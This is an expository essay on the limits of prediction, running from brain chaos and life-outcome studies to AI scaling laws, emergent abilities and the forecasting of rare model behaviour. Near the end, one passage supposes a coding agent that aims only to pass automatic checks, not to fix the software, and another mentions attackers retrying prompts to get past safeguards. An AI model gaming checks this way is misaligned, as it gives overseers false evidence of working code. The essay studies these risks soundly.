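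*How critical is brain criticality?* (O'Byrne and Jerbi, 2022) reviews a rival view, that healthy brains operate near a critical point between order and disorder. If each step of activity multiplies a small disturbance by σ, then n steps multiply it by σⁿ. The disturbance dies out if σ is below 1, grows exponentially if σ is above 1, and stays the same size on average at the critical point, where σ is 1. In a brain just on the chaotic side, with a σ of 1.01, an error would take about 70 steps to double.

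The two views conflict less than they seem to, because researchers measure different things. One spike may lead to about one further spike on average, after accounting for inhibition, while two nearly identical brains still come to fire in different patterns. Signals averaged over many neurons may also be closer to the critical point than individual spikes are. The matter is hard to settle from whole-brain recordings. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) points out that scalp electrodes rarely let researchers tell chaos from noise, except in unusual conditions such as an epileptic seizure.

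According to AI Impacts, chaos in neurons typically has a Lyapunov time of less than a second. With a Lyapunov time of 0.1 seconds and a starting error one millionth of the tolerance, the prediction horizon is 0.1 × ln(1,000,000), or about 1.4 seconds. If the relevant activity is chaotic, a whole brain emulation, which is a computer simulation of a particular brain, could therefore match the original spike for spike only briefly.

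Behaviour can be easier to predict than spikes, because many patterns of spikes can produce the same word. A woman who tells a stranger her name today will give the same name tomorrow. But small details of neural activity may sometimes affect what an animal does. *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks is achieved through anti-correlations between the in- and out-degree of connectivity* cites experiments in which rodents could detect when researchers made a single cortical neuron fire rapidly. A finely balanced decision might therefore depend on activity that nobody could forecast, but these experiments do not show how often that happens.

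### The Fragile Families Challenge

Forecasts of a person's life a few years ahead usually use facts about family, school, health and work rather than data on neurons. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, tested how well such facts predict life outcomes. They used a study of families who had children in large American cities around 2000. The data they released covered 4,242 families, with 12,942 variables for each, collected between the child's birth and age nine.

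The task was to predict six outcomes at age 15. Two concerned the child (school grades and grit, or perseverance). Two concerned the household (material hardship and eviction), and two concerned the main carer (losing a job and taking part in job training). Researchers from many fields formed 160 teams that submitted valid entries. They could see the outcomes for half the families and had to predict those of the rest. The organisers scored each entry on families whose outcomes no team had seen, using

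R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is the true outcome, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average outcome among the families used for training. Perfect predictions score 1, and predicting the average for everyone scores 0.

The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 reduces the typical error by only 11 per cent compared with guessing the average, because √0.8 is about 0.89. A score of 0.05 reduces it by about 2.5 per cent.

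The organisers also built a simple benchmark model with four variables. Three described the mother when the child was born (her race or ethnicity, marital status and education), and the fourth was the same outcome, or something close to it, measured at age nine. The best entries did only slightly better than this model, and many did worse.

Different methods made similar mistakes. Even the two most different sets of predictions were closer to each other than the best set was to the actual outcomes. Every team predicted many ordinary cases well but did badly on children with unusually high or low grades. A more sophisticated method was therefore unlikely to help much with these data. A real forecast would have been harder, because the teams could learn from the outcomes of other 15-year-olds in the same study.

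A forecast with a low R² can still be useful, particularly when the event is rare. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach for quantifying predictive accuracy with binary outcomes* reports that 6 per cent of families in the training data were evicted, compared with 21 per cent for job loss, and that R² values are hard to compare across such outcomes. Suppose a model correctly gave a tenth of families a 30 per cent risk of eviction and the rest a 3.3 per cent risk. That tenth would include half of all evictions, which could be very useful to a housing charity, but the model's R² would be only about 0.11, and the actual entries did worse than this.

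Sara McLanahan, one of the organisers, told Princeton SPIA (2020) that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories are missing some important variables. She thought it was too early to know which.

### Why the errors persist

To find out, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 families from the study. They deliberately included many children whose grades had been much better or worse than the best model predicted. They divide the average squared error of a forecast into two parts:

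E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E(Y | X))²]

X is the recorded data about a child, Y is the child's grades and f(X) is the model's prediction of them. The first part, irreducible error, is the variation in grades among children with identical recorded data. The second, learning error, is the gap between f(X) and the true average grades of those children.

Some irreducible error comes from events after the last measurement. Bella had a happy childhood, but her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school. Charles attended an online school and worked in the basement, where he played video games and fell behind. The model predicted that his grade average for that term would be 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4, but he reported 1.75. His grades recovered after his mother banned him from working in the basement.

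Other facts existed early enough to be used in the predictions, but the survey didn't record them. Lola did much better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour got her ready for school each morning while her mother was caught up in illegal activities. Hennessey did much worse than predicted. She had said in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the most negative answer available, but in the interview she described physical fights and calls to the police.

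These stories are plausible, but families may find a cause for almost any result in hindsight. Lundberg and colleagues reduced one source of bias by having an interviewer who did not know the child's grades lead each conversation. Still, 40 interviews cannot show how much of the total error each cause produces. The team found no short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions.

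Asking more questions also makes learning harder. Even if an expert reduced the 12,942 variables to 1,000 and allowed only pairs of them to interact, a model would have 500,500 numbers to estimate from 2,121 children. Searching for weather analogues is difficult for the same reason. Adding more facts about each family reduces irreducible error but may increase learning error, while adding more families reduces only learning error.

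Later survey results have been similar, as the title of *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (2026) indicates. Government records can supply more facts about more people.

### Life2vec and the trouble with comparing scores

Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023), in *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, used records of more than three million residents of Denmark. Their model, life2vec, is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. It treats a life as a text in which each job, payment or hospital diagnosis is a short, dated sentence. They trained it on events from 2008 to 2015, partly by hiding some words and having it fill them in, and then trained it to predict who would die in the next four years. They contrasted their results with those of the Fragile Families Challenge and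 presented them as evidence that accurate predictions about individuals are possible.

Scientific American's *Can this AI Tool Predict Your Death?* reported that life2vec was more than 78 per cent accurate. That figure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of deaths and the share of survivals that the model predicts correctly. Predicting that everyone will survive scores 50 per cent on this measure, because it is right about every survivor and wrong about every death.

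The supplement to the published version also gives the Matthews correlation, which measures how closely yes-or-no predictions match outcomes. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guesses. The researchers corrected it for people whose fate was unknown. Its square is roughly equivalent to R².

| Method | Balanced accuracy | Matthews correlation | Correlation squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| life2vec | 78.8% | 0.41 | 0.17 |
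| Older type of neural network | 77.8% | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Logistic regression on event counts | 63.9% | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Age and sex only | 55.5% | 0.06 | 0.003 |
| Everyone survives | 50% | 0 | 0 |

On this rough scale, life2vec's 0.17 for predicting death falls within the range of the best scores in the Fragile Families Challenge, while its squared correlation for predicting who would leave Denmark is about 0.03. The comparison is loose, because a yes-or-no answer discards some of the information in the model's prediction, and death is a different outcome from school grades. But the Danish result does not show that individual lives are much more predictable than the Challenge suggested. Most of life2vec's advantage over the simplest methods seems to come from the data, since an older network trained on the same records did nearly as well.

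Together, the scores imply that about 7.6 per cent of the people in the test sample died. Life2vec correctly predicted about 69 per cent of these deaths and wrongly flagged about 12 per cent of the survivors, so roughly a third of the people it flagged died. Its ordinary accuracy was about 87 per cent. Predicting that everyone would survive would have been right 92 per cent of the time, but it would have identified none of the people who died.

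The test sample was only partly random. If the rates of success and error were the same in a group where 1.5 per cent die within four years, only about one in twelve of the people flagged would die in that time.

The model also predicted deaths in the first year more accurately than later ones. Savcisens and colleagues looked at five people who died although the model had given them a very low risk of death. Two had accidents, two had cancer (brain and cervical) and one had a heart attack. Someone's job and hospital history may contain no sign of such a death four years ahead.

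Births are also hard to predict from population registers. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest to predict who would have a child in the Netherlands. One entry was a transformer trained on about 19 million life sequences. Many births depend on plans, relationships and biological chance that do not appear in official records.

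### Songs in parallel worlds

Nobody can raise Bella again to see whether her life would turn out the same way, but Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran a similar test for popular music in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. On their website, Music Lab, 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands and download the ones they liked.

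The site assigned each visitor at random to one of several groups. In one group, people saw only the names of the bands and songs. In eight others, which the researchers called worlds, people also saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. All the worlds started with the same songs and no downloads, so they were like eight reruns of the same market.

Success was more unequal in these worlds than in the group without download counts, and the same song could do well in one world and badly in another. *Is Justin Timberlake a Product of Cumulative Advantage?* (Watts, 2007) gives the example of "Lockdown", by 52metro, which came 26th of 48 among people who chose independently, first in one of the eight worlds and 40th in another. When the researchers made the counts more prominent by listing the songs in order of popularity, success became even more unequal and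 differed more between worlds.

A simple model explains how one cause can have both effects. Suppose two equally good songs, A and B, each start with a count of 1. Each listener chooses a song with a probability proportional to its count, and the count then rises by 1. The chance of any particular order of n downloads in which A gets k is

k!(n − k)! / (n + 1)!

There are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such orders. Multiplying this number by the probability of each order gives 1/(n + 1), whatever k is. After 1,000 downloads, song A is therefore as likely to have 10 of them as 500. If people had chosen independently, with each song equally likely, song A would have had between about 470 and 530 downloads in 95 per cent of cases.

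In this model, a small early lead attracts more downloads, so the result is unequal. Chance decides which song gets that lead, so the result is also unpredictable at the start. The uncertainty shrinks as the counts grow, however, so the model is not chaotic. If the first 100 downloads split evenly, song A's final share will be between about 40 and 60 per cent in 95 per cent of cases. A forecaster who cannot pick the winner beforehand may therefore predict the result quite well after watching the first few days.

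Quality still mattered in the real experiment. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. Each world had only several hundred listeners, mostly young people choosing free music, so the effect may be larger or smaller in a commercial market. The experiment is still better evidence of a real limit on prediction than a failed forecast would be. Nobody could have used more information about the songs to predict which world would favour "Lockdown", because the song was the same in all of them.

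### Forecasts that change what happens

In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) used the same kind of website but reversed the popularity ranking partway through, so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. The false ranking partly came true for most songs, as people downloaded what seemed popular, but the very best songs gradually recovered.

When people's beliefs about an outcome help to determine it, social scientists call this reflexivity. *Exit polls, turnout, and bandwagon voting* (Morton, Muller and colleagues, 2015) measures the effect outside the laboratory, in French elections. Voters in some French overseas territories used to vote after exit polls from mainland France had made the national result public, until a reform had them vote first. The paper uses this change to estimate that knowing the projected result reduced turnout by about 11 percentage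 points, enough to make a turnout forecast that ignored the exit polls badly wrong. Knowing the result also made those who did vote more likely to choose the expected winner.

A public forecast can sometimes be accurate even though people react to it. Suppose that 60 per cent of drivers will head for the mountains to watch an eclipse if nobody forecasts traffic, and that every 10 percentage points in the announced share persuades 5 per cent of all drivers not to go. A forecast of 60 per cent would be wrong, because only 30 per cent would go, but a forecast of 40 per cent would be correct. Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that an election forecast that stays accurate after it is announced always exists if the public's reaction changes continuously with the number announced. But to find it, the forecaster has to know how people will react, which may be as hard to predict as the original outcome.

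### Habits, rates and average effects

People's daily movements are much easier to predict than their life outcomes six years ahead. Song, Qu and colleagues (2010), in *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility*, studied three months of records from 50,000 mobile phone users. They estimated from the regularity of the records that an ideal method could predict which phone mast a typical person would be near in the next hour with at most 93 per cent accuracy. Much of the predictability comes from people staying where they are, especially at night.

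Rates over large groups can be steady even when nobody can predict which individuals will be affected. If 100,000 people each have an independent 0.3 per cent risk of dying this year, about 300 will die, with a typical deviation of √300, or 17. This estimate fails in an epidemic because everyone's risk rises at once. A group average may also reveal little about one person. The best model in *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans* predicted individual lifespans from social and demographic facts with an R² of 0.013, and most of its predictions fell between ages 76 and 82.

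Experiments on people also depend on averages. If a message shifts the average answer to a survey question by a fifth of a standard deviation, researchers with 500 people in each group can measure that shift to within about 0.06 standard deviations. But the message explains only about 1 per cent of the variation in people's answers.

Language models can predict many such shifts. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, collected 70 survey experiments in the United States with 476 measured effects. They prompted GPT-4 to predict how different kinds of Americans would respond in each condition, and averaged the answers. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones. The correlation was just as high for experiments that were still unpublished when the model was trained, so memorised results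 cannot explain the accuracy. But the predicted effects tended to be too large, which a correlation does not measure.

Models can also predict individual choices over very short horizons. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained a language model called Centaur on more than 10 million choices from 160 psychology experiments. It predicted the choices of new participants better than existing psychological models in almost every experiment. Centaur usually predicts a person's next choice given their earlier ones in the same experiment, which is much easier than predicting a teenager's grades from data collected at age nine.

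Text can contain information about a person that survey questions miss. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* used essays by people born in Britain in 1958. According to the paper, the results may not apply to pupils today.

*A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model could stand in for a particular person. The researchers gave the model each participant's answers to extensive earlier surveys, then compared its new answers with the participant's own across 164 outcomes in 19 studies. The average correlation was only about 0.2, which means the model explained about 4 per cent of the variation between people. The detailed personal data helped the model capture differences between participants, but did little to improve its predictions of anyone's exact answers or of the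 group's average.

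## AI systems: predictable averages and uncertain behaviour

Language models predict the average result of an experiment on people better than they predict one person's answers. Similarly, developers can often estimate a model's average error in predicting text before they train it, but they find it harder to forecast its score on a particular test, and harder still to forecast what it will do on one occasion.

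### Training loss

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It gives a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside the network) so that the tokens that come next in the training text get higher probabilities. If p is the probability the model gave to the correct token, the training loss is the average of −ln p over the text, measured in nats, so a lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 2 nats means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of e^(−2), or about 14 per cent.

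Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because most sentences could continue in more than one way. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β the extra loss from its limited training. The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

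The team wanted to know how to divide a fixed amount of computation, which is roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, between a bigger model and more text. DeepMind had already trained a model called Gopher. Hoffmann and colleagues predicted that a smaller model trained on more text would do better for about the same computation, and trained one, Chinchilla, to find out. The formula gives these losses for the two models:

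| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited training | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla did beat Gopher on nearly every test they tried, although they acknowledged that two large runs were few to check a formula against.

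The constants themselves were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours in a published graph and found that the formula fitted them badly. Part of the error came from rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the loss from limited training by about 13 per cent for a typical dataset. The rest arose because the fitting program averaged the errors of the runs instead of adding them up, which made it stop too early. This also explained why the original confidence intervals were so narrow. Intervals that tight would have required about 600,000 training runs. The corrected formula is

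L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The corrected formula changes Chinchilla's predicted loss only slightly, from 1.94 to 1.97, but it lowers the best number of training tokens per parameter from about 70 to about 20. Hoffmann and colleagues had used the lower ratio for Chinchilla, based on their other two methods. The best ratio is hard to estimate because the loss barely depends on it. For the same amount of computation as Chinchilla, the corrected formula gives a loss of 1.974 at 20 tokens per parameter and 1.978 at 70.

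*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the best ratio of training tokens to parameters also stays nearly constant as the budget grows, because α and β are almost equal. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget. Many developers now ignore this ratio on purpose. Those who expect many users often train a small model on far more text than the ratio suggests, because a small model costs less to run.

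### How far the loss formula can be extrapolated

Marin, an open project, recently tested loss forecasting with a series of models called Delphi. According to Marin Community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the description of one of these models, the team registered a forecast for its largest run in advance. The forecast used 300 times less computation than the run and was within 0.2 per cent of the final loss.

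That is one run, but *Meta Models* (2026) compares forecasts for the seven largest runs. The Delphi team's forecast missed by 0.018 nats on average, while a plain fit of the Hoffmann formula missed by 0.149, nearly three times the predicted gap between Gopher and Chinchilla. So a careful training recipe and a better fitted law matter a great deal. *Meta Models* also describes a method that learns to correct the plain formula's errors. Its average error was half the Delphi team's, but the results of the seven runs were already available when it was tested.

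The loss is regular partly because it averages over very many predictions, much as coarse-graining smooths out the motion of molecules. But averaging does not explain why the loss follows a power law. Hoffmann and colleagues had theoretical reasons to expect exponents near one half, but measured lower ones. Forecasters have to estimate the exponents from small training runs, as hydrographers estimate a port's tidal constituents from its past water levels.

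The further a forecast extends beyond the pilot runs, the more a small error in an exponent matters. Suppose the reducible part of the loss (everything above E) falls as C^(−a), where C is the amount of computation. If the estimate of a is too low by 0.02, a forecast for 300 times the computation of the pilot runs will overestimate the reducible part by about 12 per cent (300^0.02 ≈ 1.12). *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) adds that a change in the data or the training method can alter the curve itself. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Hoffmann formula's predictions became much worse as the gap between the fitted runs and the target grew.

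The reverse question, how much computation is needed to reach a given loss, is much harder to answer. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the same formula to four published series of models, then looked for other curves that matched the data at least as well as the standard method's. When the curves were extended to 300 times the largest run, their estimates of the computation needed to reach a target loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146. Some of this spread arose because the standard method stopped short of the best fit. But in an example with artificial data, the estimates from two curves within 1 per cent of the best fit still differed by a factor of 75.

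This happens because the loss curve is nearly flat at large scales. By the corrected formula, lowering Chinchilla's loss by another 0.03 nats would take about three times as much computation. A forecast may therefore predict the loss accurately enough but still be useless for planning a budget. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, concludes that no known procedure guarantees a good fit.

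### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

People who use a model care about what it can do, and they cannot tell from a loss of 1.97 nats whether it can solve an equation. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They argued that nobody can predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models. *Emergence* (2025) gives the example of modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. Models did no better than chance until their training reached about 10²² operations, and then improved rapidly. Wei and colleagues listed 137 emergent abilities.

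In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance that each token is right | 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
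|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the whole answer is right | 0.1% | 3% | 11% | 35% | 60% |

A steady improvement in the top row looks like a sudden new ability in the bottom row. Researchers who gave credit for each correct token would see no jump. Marin Community reports this pattern in the Delphi models, whose test scores stay near chance below about 10²¹ operations even while the probabilities the models assign to the right answers improve smoothly.

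Schaeffer and colleagues' argument makes the jump easier to forecast, but the jump can still matter. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, so whole-answer accuracy, in the bottom row, may be what matters to a user. It is also more sensitive to errors in the forecast of per-token accuracy. If a forecaster expects each token to be right 85 per cent of the time and the true figure is 90, the forecast for the whole answer is 20 per cent instead of 35.

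Some jumps may also be real. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) presents a retrieval task that a transformer cannot solve without a minimum number of layers, however the answers are scored. This proves that true thresholds are possible, but because the task was designed to have one, it is weak evidence about the 137 abilities on the list. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, reports that on some tasks, models that differ only in their random starting values split into two groups, one with the ability and one without it. Their average score can then improve gradually with scale even though each model either gains the ability or fails to. A forecaster could predict what share of such models will succeed, but not whether a particular model will.

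### How often test scores follow a smooth law

A forecaster can try to predict test scores in two steps, first from computation to loss and then from loss to the score. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often the second step works. They went back to an earlier study of 46 tasks and looked for a close fit to

y = a e^(cx) + b

where y is the test score and x measures how badly the model predicts a sample of text. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39 per cent, improved in this smooth way. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear curve, or showed no trend.

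The 39 per cent depends on the experimental setup as well as the tasks. Lourie and colleagues compared results on ten of the tasks with those from a second research group. Scores on one test of common sense rose and fell in the first group's models but followed a clean curve in the second's. On another test, the second group's models were too similar in loss for any trend to show. Measuring loss on computer code instead of ordinary web pages could also reverse which training data looked better. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that the link between loss and ability is close as long as the training data stay the same. Companies often change their data from one model to the next, so they may be unable to rely on that link when they need it.

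Lourie and colleagues allowed that better techniques might make scores more predictable, and one has since done so on some hard tests. The main difficulty is that small models score zero, which leaves no trend to extend. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, made the tests easier by giving the model part of a worked solution, much as a teacher might show a pupil the first few lines. In its simplest form, their formula for accuracy is

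accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = β₁C + β₂H + β₃

Here C is the logarithm of the model's size or training computation, and H is the amount of help. More help has the same effect on z as more scale. The researchers can therefore fit the formula to small models that have had help, then set H to zero to forecast a large model's accuracy without help. The version they used lets accuracy have a minimum above zero and a maximum below 100 per cent.

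They tested it on the Delphi models with school mathematics problems. From models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, they forecast the accuracy of one trained with a thousand times more. Their forecast was within 3 percentage points of the true 25.9 per cent, while the usual method's was 13 points too low. Across several families of models and three tests, the median error fell from 21 points to 4.3. These models already existed, so nobody has yet shown that the method works as well for a forecast made before training. It also needs worked solutions or a stronger model that can supply the help, and a developer has neither for a task that no one can do yet.

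### Trends across the whole field

Forecasts for the whole field extend the record of the best systems from every company, whatever methods those companies used. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a system completes half the time. In March 2025, METR estimated that the horizon had been doubling about every seven months. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, but only 89 days since 2024.

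The choice between these two doubling times matters more than any error in measuring a single system. Over two years, a doubling time of 196 days multiplies the horizon by about 13, and one of 89 days multiplies it by about 295. Past data do not show which to use, because a recent speed-up may last or fade. METR also cannot easily check the projections with its current tasks. In May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and the best system it had measured was already at that level.

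Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one steadier index. Using data up to December 2025, it estimated in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score was rising by about 15 points a year. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the index rose from 150 to 167, or about 16 points a year, so the simple trend held up well over the months after the estimate. But a point on the index does not correspond to any particular task, so a correct forecast of the index does not show what the next system will be able to do.

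Expert judgement has often done worse than such trends, usually by being too cautious. Hoffmann and colleagues cite a 2021 contest in which 73 forecasters predicted the best score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Their average forecast for June 2023 was 63.4 per cent, but the language model Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent more than a year before that date. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. A trend is therefore a useful baseline for judging expert forecasts, as persistence is for solar flares, although it contains no information about what would end it.

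### Single training runs

Two training runs with the same recipe can end at nearly the same loss and still produce different networks. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made extremely small changes to one of two otherwise identical runs. A change early in training reliably sent the two networks towards different solutions, while the same change later had much less effect.

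Swapping two neurons in a network, along with their connections, changes the list of parameters but not what the network does. Kwok and colleagues therefore also compared the networks after matching their neurons as well as possible. In another test, they blended the two sets of parameters in varying proportions. If the blends have a much higher loss than either network, there is a barrier between the networks, and training has led them to separate solutions.

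The sensitivity fades during training, unlike in weather, where a disturbance on any day eventually changes the forecast. The scaling formula still holds, because it predicts the loss and not the parameters. But a developer who trains the same model twice cannot assume that the results of a safety test on one copy apply to the other, because the two may have the same average error and still respond differently to an unusual request.

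A trained model is easier to study than a person or a storm. Its developer has every parameter and can run it thousands of times from the same starting point, which amounts to an ensemble forecast with no measurement error. The uncertainty is in the inputs, because nobody can list everything users will type.

### Estimating rare behaviour

A behaviour that occurs once in a million answers will probably not appear in 10,000 tests. If a behaviour's true frequency is p, the chance that it never appears in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. If it never appears in 10,000 tests, a developer can therefore rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only frequencies above about 3 in 10,000. A model that gives a million answers a day could still produce the behaviour about 300 times a day.

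*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) gets more information from each test by estimating a prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the prompt will make the model produce the unwanted behaviour. The method can estimate this even when the behaviour never appears, because multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to each token in a harmful answer gives the probability of the whole answer. It then extrapolates from the prompts with the highest probabilities to the worst prompt in a much larger set.

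Suppose, as a simplified example, that a developer tests 10,000 prompts and finds that 100 have an elicitation probability above one in a million, 10 have one above one in 100,000, and 1 has one above one in 10,000. Prompts become ten times rarer with each tenfold rise in probability. If the pattern continues, the worst of 10 million prompts will have an elicitation probability of about 10 per cent, a thousand times higher than anything in the test.

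The forecast depends heavily on the pattern continuing. If prompts with a probability above one in 10,000 become 20 times rarer with each tenfold rise in probability, the worst of the 10 million has a probability of about 2 per cent instead of 10. Forecasters could easily make an error of this size because they estimate the slope from a handful of extreme prompts. The estimate also assumes that real users send the same kinds of prompt as the testers. Someone trying to break the model's safeguards does not choose prompts at random, and may try many times. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* cites earlier work which found that the share of harmful requests that get through rises predictably with the number of attempts. Forecasters can therefore estimate some of this risk too, if they know how many times attackers will try.

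### Why a chess win is predictable when the moves are not

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as running programs or opening web pages, without a person directing each one. If a forecaster could predict each step with 99 per cent accuracy, and the errors were independent, the chance of correctly predicting 100 steps in a row would be about 37 per cent. The forecaster might still be right that the agent will finish the task.

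Chess is a clear example. The Elo system gives each player a rating based on past results. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A is

S = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A player who is 400 points stronger has an expected score of 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. This could mean 91 wins and 9 losses in 100 games, or 82 wins and 18 draws. At 800 points the expected score is 0.99.

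Forecasting a win for the stronger player doesn't require predicting the moves, because a great many different games end that way. When the opponent does something unexpected, the stronger player finds another way to win, much as a good pinball player keeps catching the ball to bring it back under control. A weaker player could not predict all of the stronger player's moves, because anyone who could would be able to play them and would be just as strong.

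The same reasoning works for an AI agent with a long record on similar tasks. METR's time horizon is a forecast of this kind, since it predicts how often a system will succeed, not how. But the Elo formula also assumes that both players are trying to win, and a player's aims affect the result more when the player is more capable. Suppose one player is rated 400 points above the other, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the stronger player has taken a bribe to lose. That player can resign, so their expected score falls from 0.91 to about 0.82. The same chance of a bribe would lower the weaker player's expected score only from 0.09 to about 0.08.

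A long record of success may not reveal an AI system's goal. One coding agent might aim to write working software, while another aims only to pass the automatic checks. As long as the checks catch every fault, both agents do the same things, and a thousand successful tasks are equally likely from either. A developer who initially saw a 10 per cent chance that an agent had the second goal should still see a 10 per cent chance afterwards. The agents behave differently only when one of them finds a way to pass the checks without fixing the software, and a more capable agent is more likely to find one. To tell them apart, the developer has to think of a situation in which the two goals lead to different actions and test the agents in it.

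Even when an AI system's goal is known, its users may need to predict how it will pursue that goal as well as whether it will succeed. In chess, the method is rarely a concern because the rules limit how a player can win. An agent with access to a company's computers has far more options, and some of them could do serious damage even if the agent achieves its goal.

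## The argument that minds are too complex for machines to match

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe, the founder of a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that no machine will ever match human intelligence. They reason that the brain is a complex system, and that mathematics cannot predict such systems well enough for anyone to reproduce one in a computer. The second edition (2025) keeps the core of this argument.

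Their target is artificial general intelligence, or general AI. They define it as AI that is at least as intelligent as people, or that copes about as well as people do with the problems of the world around them. In simplified form, the argument has five steps:

1. General AI needs technology at least as intelligent as a human being.
2. The only way to build such technology is to emulate the human neurocognitive system (the brain and nervous system) in software.
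3. Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. No such model is possible for a complex system.
5. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.

If all five claims are true, general AI is impossible, so a critic has to reject at least one. None of them depends on the existence of a soul. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the brain obeys the laws of physics, but deny that anyone can use those laws to predict what it will do.

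They use "impossible" to mean mathematically impossible, like solving the halting problem (telling for every program whether it will stop), not just beyond present technology. They extend the claim to animals as clever as crows. Smith told the University at Buffalo, in *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus.

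### Seven marks of a complex system

Landgrebe and Smith call a system "complex" only if it has at least one of seven properties. They call a system with many interacting parts but none of these properties "complicated".

| Property | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Evolution | The system gains and loses parts, and the kinds of part can change |
| Element-dependent interactions | Different kinds of part interact in different ways, as proteins do in a cell |
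| Force overlay | Several of the basic forces of physics act together |
| Non-ergodicity | The average over one system's history differs from the average over many copies of it |
| Drivenness | A supply of energy keeps the system from settling into equilibrium |
| Context dependence | The boundary between the system and its surroundings keeps changing |
| Chaos | Small differences in the starting state grow exponentially |

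Living things usually have all seven properties of a complex system. A "logic system" has none, and its behaviour can be predicted "almost exactly", according to the book (quoted in Rapaport, 2023, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*). A nuclear reactor is a logic system while it works normally and becomes a complex system if it runs out of control. In the book's view, every computer program is a logic system, including a language model with billions of parameters.

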